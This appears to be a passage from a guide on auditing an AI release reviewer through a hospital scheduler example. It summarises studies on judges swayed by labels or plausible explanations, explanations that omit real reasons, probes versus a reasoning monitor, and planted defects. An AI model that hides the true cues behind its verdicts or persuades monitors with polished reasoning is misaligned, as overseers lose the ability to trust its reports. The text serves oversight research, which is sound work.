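A hospital can test a model's approval by changing the file, the order of the work or the reviewer, and seeing whether the verdict changes. It can do this without deciding whether to believe the model's reasons.

### Repeating the review with one detail changed

To compare approval rates for the scheduler with and without the launch note, an experimenter has to remove other traces of the date, such as a staff rota that starts on Monday. She keeps the model version, prompt and settings the same, and starts each run in a new session so that the model can't read its earlier verdicts. If the note raises approvals from 52% to 78%, as in the invented example, about 50 runs with the note and 50 without give her an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

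A hospital with many old release files can test the reviewer more generally by having it review each file twice, once with a launch note and once without. *Context Over Content* (2026) uses a similar paired design, in which only the stated consequences of a verdict change. It applies McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose verdict changed. Suppose the hospital tests 100 files, and adding the note turns 20 other verdicts into approvals and 6 approvals into other verdicts. If the note had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

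A model that approves everything would pass both tests, because its verdict never depends on the date. The experimenter therefore also needs copies in which the verdict ought to change, for example with 20 alarm failures instead of 3. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested both kinds of edit on seven models that judged whether claims went beyond their evidence. Verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as reformatting, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The models were worst at noticing firmer wording, and removing a hedge changed just 21% of verdicts. A model might well miss the difference if a team rewrote "the alarm warned staff in most scenarios we ran" as "the alarm warns staff".

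These figures depend partly on where the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts. They compared the judges at settings where the judges rarely reacted to harmless edits. With a looser cut-off, the judges would have caught more of the real changes.

Repeating the review with varied inputs catches cues that influenced the verdict but went unmentioned in the reasoning, as well as verdicts that don't depend on the evidence. It takes dozens or hundreds of model runs but little staff time. It misses any influence nobody thought to vary, and a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong.

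### Recording the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues, who proposed cue invariance, also tested a way of getting closer to it. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, A and B. In most experiments, one model had written both as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels
- labels crediting A to a language model and B to a traditional program, which the researchers treat as the true labels
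- the same labels swapped
- a badge that sounded credible but carried no information
- swapped labels, then the true labels after the first verdict

An ordinary judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. A structured judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the researchers' own method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on those four criteria and quoted the passages that supported them, without giving scores or a verdict. The researchers then locked the notes so the judge couldn't revise them. The judge scored each summary from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determined the verdict.

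| Result, range across five judges | Ordinary | Structured | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A, no labels | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Chose A, true labels | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Chose A, swapped labels | 75–100% | 65–90% | 4–9% |
| Chose A, uninformative badge | 23–100% | 13–88% | 4–10% |
| Changed verdict after labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

Labels barely affected the judges that worked from locked notes. Structured judges recognised most pairs as ties without labels, but labels swayed them almost as much as they swayed ordinary judges. When the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident, the structured judges followed the cue more than the ordinary ones did. Criteria such as fluency may have given them more chances to reward polish, so a checklist alone may do little to protect a release review.

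The paper's main text treats the ordinary judges as almost unaffected by the misleading swapped labels, but its appendix treats them as strongly anchored by those labels. The judges chose A about half the time without labels and at least 75% of the time with swapped ones, so the labels changed many verdicts.

Even when labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tapwal and colleagues don't separate this result by method, so it provides no evidence that locking the notes made explanations more stable under labels. The values are also odd, because under their formula, drift this high means that two explanations of the same verdict pointed in largely opposite directions. In the padding test, where they do report each method separately, drift was 0.08 to 0.11 with locked notes and 0.14 to 0.18 for ordinary judges.

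A judge that called every pair a tie would also ignore labels. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so the locked-notes judges were probably right to call so many ties. But these comparisons can't show whether the judges would notice a summary that was worse, the kind of sensitivity that Chen, Chen and colleagues found lacking.

For the scheduler, one model call could copy out the facts and where they appear in the file: 3 failures in 40 scenarios, 160 scenarios not run, and two safeguards unfinished. A second call would see only these notes and give the verdict. If the notes omit the launch date, it can't influence the second call. A manager can also check each quotation against the file. But the first call still reads the whole file and might leave out the 160 missing scenarios. The method also requires at least one extra call, and the reviewer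 may more often decline to give a verdict.

### Fixing the stated reason and asking again

Suppose the model writes that the scheduler isn't ready because the alarm failed three times. The team can change the 3 failures to 0 in a copy of the file and ask again. If the model now approves much more often, the failures mattered. If it still refuses, the stated reason may be false, or the model may have another sufficient reason it didn't mention.

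Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of denied requests that leave out some of the reasons for denial. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model's explanation correctly cited the assets but omitted the home, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, reapply and be denied again.

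The study used seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. A program could apply these rules exactly and check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the denial. Three judge models rated explanations that 20 models wrote. Most of the cases had several independent reasons for denial. The AUC columns show how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't.

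| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons | AUC of that rating | AUC when asked whether acting on the explanation would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Asking judges whether the reasons were correct was nearly useless for this purpose, because a correct reason may be only one of several obstacles. Asking about the outcome worked well with the two better judges. The explanations also improved when the prompt asked for every rule that caused the denial. In the 14 open models that started below 90%, this raised the share of explanations that could lead to approval by 14 to 61 percentage points.

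A release review differs from these cases because no exact rule determines the verdict, and the model explains its own decision rather than someone else's. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a list of reasons is complete than about whether the reasons are sincere.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested models' explanations of their own decisions in eight set-ups, four of which were the same model at different reasoning levels. Each model matched invented clients with financial advisers and named the three client details that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one detail at a time and asked again three times. In 57.6% of recommendations, at least one unnamed detail affected the choice more than the weakest named one did. This figure overstates the problem because 15 unnamed details were compared with the weakest of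 three named ones. In a second task, where models rated the risk of prompts with only three or four risk factors, the figure was 25.8%.

Asking a model what would change its approval is no substitute for changing the evidence and seeing whether the approval changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models struggle to name a small change that would reverse their answer. They tend to propose one so large that a reversal reveals little about what the answer depended on.

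For the scheduler, the team should ask the model to list every obstacle to approval, then edit the file to fix each one separately and all of them together. Suppose the model lists the alarm failures and the unfinished safeguards. If fixing only one leaves approvals near 5% but fixing both raises them to 85%, both obstacles affect its decision. If approvals stay near 5% with both fixed, the list was incomplete or wrong. The same test works on an approval. If the model's stated reason for approving is that nurses check every dose, the team can delete that line and see whether the model still approves. The test takes a few dozen runs and careful editing, since an incident log elsewhere in the file may still mention the failures. It won't identify an influence that the model never lists.

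### Reading activations

An auditor who can read a model's activations can look for a cue's influence even if the model's written reasoning never mentions it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the question's metadata.

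They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. A reader who sees only the hinted response can't easily tell whether it is motivated or aligned, just as a manager can't tell which approvals depend on the launch note.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could distinguish motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. The researchers also compared probes with a monitor, GPT-5 nano, that read the model's full reasoning. They compared them only on motivated and aligned responses, because resistant ones can be identified from the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor, and one applied at the end did better, though only slightly for the Llama model.

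The comparison put the monitor at a disadvantage. For two of the three types of hint, the researchers excluded reasoning that contained words such as "expert" or "metadata", which left little for the monitor to detect. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

In one set-up, a different probe predicted which option the hint favoured. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. The model apparently returned to the hint as it approached its answer, which fits Turpin's observation that biased reasoning often goes wrong only in its last lines.

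A probe with an AUC in this range is too inaccurate for judging individual approvals. Suppose 26 of 78 approvals depend on the launch note, and a probe flags 70% of those and 30% of the others, which corresponds to an AUC of about 77%. It would flag about 18 approvals that depend on the note and 16 that don't, so almost half of its warnings would be false.

The experiment used small open models, multiple-choice questions and known hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and type of hint, usually with thousands of questions. A hospital would need similar training data about launch dates, and the resulting probe might not detect the influence of a famous author. A trained probe takes little compute to run, but outsiders can't use one on a commercial model whose developer keeps the activations private.

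### Planting defects in the file

A hospital can estimate how often its reviewer approves unready systems by planting known defects in release files. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve reviewing systems this way, inserting 357 errors of three severities into 30 scientific papers. They also ran the systems on clean copies, because a reviewer that objects to everything will find every planted error.

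Realistic defects are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. Making harder ones meant deleting text so that a reviewer had to notice the omission. For the scheduler, a tester could delete the page that explains how the team chose the 40 alarm scenarios.

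A reviewer can also reject a defective file for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code change that let users reach other projects' data. An automated reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the code displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the data exposed. On twelve real vulnerabilities, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked ten changes but correctly identified the vulnerability and supported that finding in only four. The researchers' own system also blocked ten changes and met that standard in all of them, but it had an unfair advantage because it had originally discovered the twelve vulnerabilities.

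A tester who plants defects to check a reviewer should write down in advance what counts as finding each one, and score the diagnosis separately from the verdict. Even then, a small test is weak evidence. A reviewer that finds all of 20 planted defects could still miss up to about one in seven similar ones, at a one-sided 95% confidence limit. It could also miss kinds of faults the tester didn't imagine. Most of the expert time goes into writing defects that a careful person would find but a careless one would miss.

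### Adding reviewers and controlling what they see

A second reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

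On the main set of questions, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would hardly ever have been unanimously wrong. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people were divided on many of the questions.

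Having someone read the alarm's test log would therefore help more than adding a tenth model. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar approach for factual claims. When a panel's approval carries a high risk of shared error, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of relying on the votes.

What the second reviewer reads before judging also matters. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judged answers with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations made them reject wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often on average. Of the answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, they accepted 36–39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the added text offered no support for the answer. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more critical when given explanations.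 Bad reasoning also persuaded Howe and Carroll's small monitor, and Tu and colleagues found much the same pattern when a model judged its own answers.

A second reviewer should read the file and record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's reasoning. She can then read that reasoning and note any fact that changes her mind. This protects her from a persuasive argument but requires a full second review. If she disagrees with the first verdict, she may also find faults in the reasoning that aren't there. In *Critical or Compliant?*, readers reported more errors when the model's verdict was wrong, even in reasoning that contained none.

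Earlier reviews can anchor a new one too, as the copied review of the Opus 4.8 card suggests. A hospital can leave old reviews out of the file. The new reviewer might then overlook a fault that the old one had found, so the hospital should hand over the old review once the new verdict is on record. This takes little effort, but two similar models can still make the same mistake independently.

### The record to ask for with a sign-off

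An auditor needs enough material to repeat these checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues froze the code version and the scoring rules before grading any review. *JustDiag!* (2026), a system that diagnoses the causes of faults, has one judge assess the outcome and another the justification, and both work from exported records instead of hidden reasoning. A hospital could keep a similar record for the scheduler.

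| What to ask for | Example for the scheduler |
|---|---|
| The exact file, prompt, model version and settings | A saved copy that includes the note about Monday |
| Every run, including refusals and abandoned ones | 78 approvals in 100 runs |
| Facts the verdict relies on, with their locations | 3 failures in 40 scenarios, from the alarm's test log |
| Standards set before the review | The highest alarm failure rate the hospital will accept |
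| All conditions and obstacles the model listed | Nurses must check every dose |
| Results with one detail changed | 52 approvals in 100 runs without the launch note |
| Results on planted defects and clean files | How many defects the reviewer found and correctly described |
| What each reviewer had read before giving a verdict | The second reviewer had not seen the first one's reasoning |
| Changes made after the first verdict | The first draft, any replies from the team and the final version |
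| The person who accepted the remaining risk | The hospital's chief pharmacist |

The record should also include the model's rationale, and its chain of thought if the provider supplies it, because the auditor can check the claims in both. But the full list of runs may matter more. If a model approves a doubtful system in half of its runs, a team that asks five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one approval, and it could file that approval alone, with a good argument attached.
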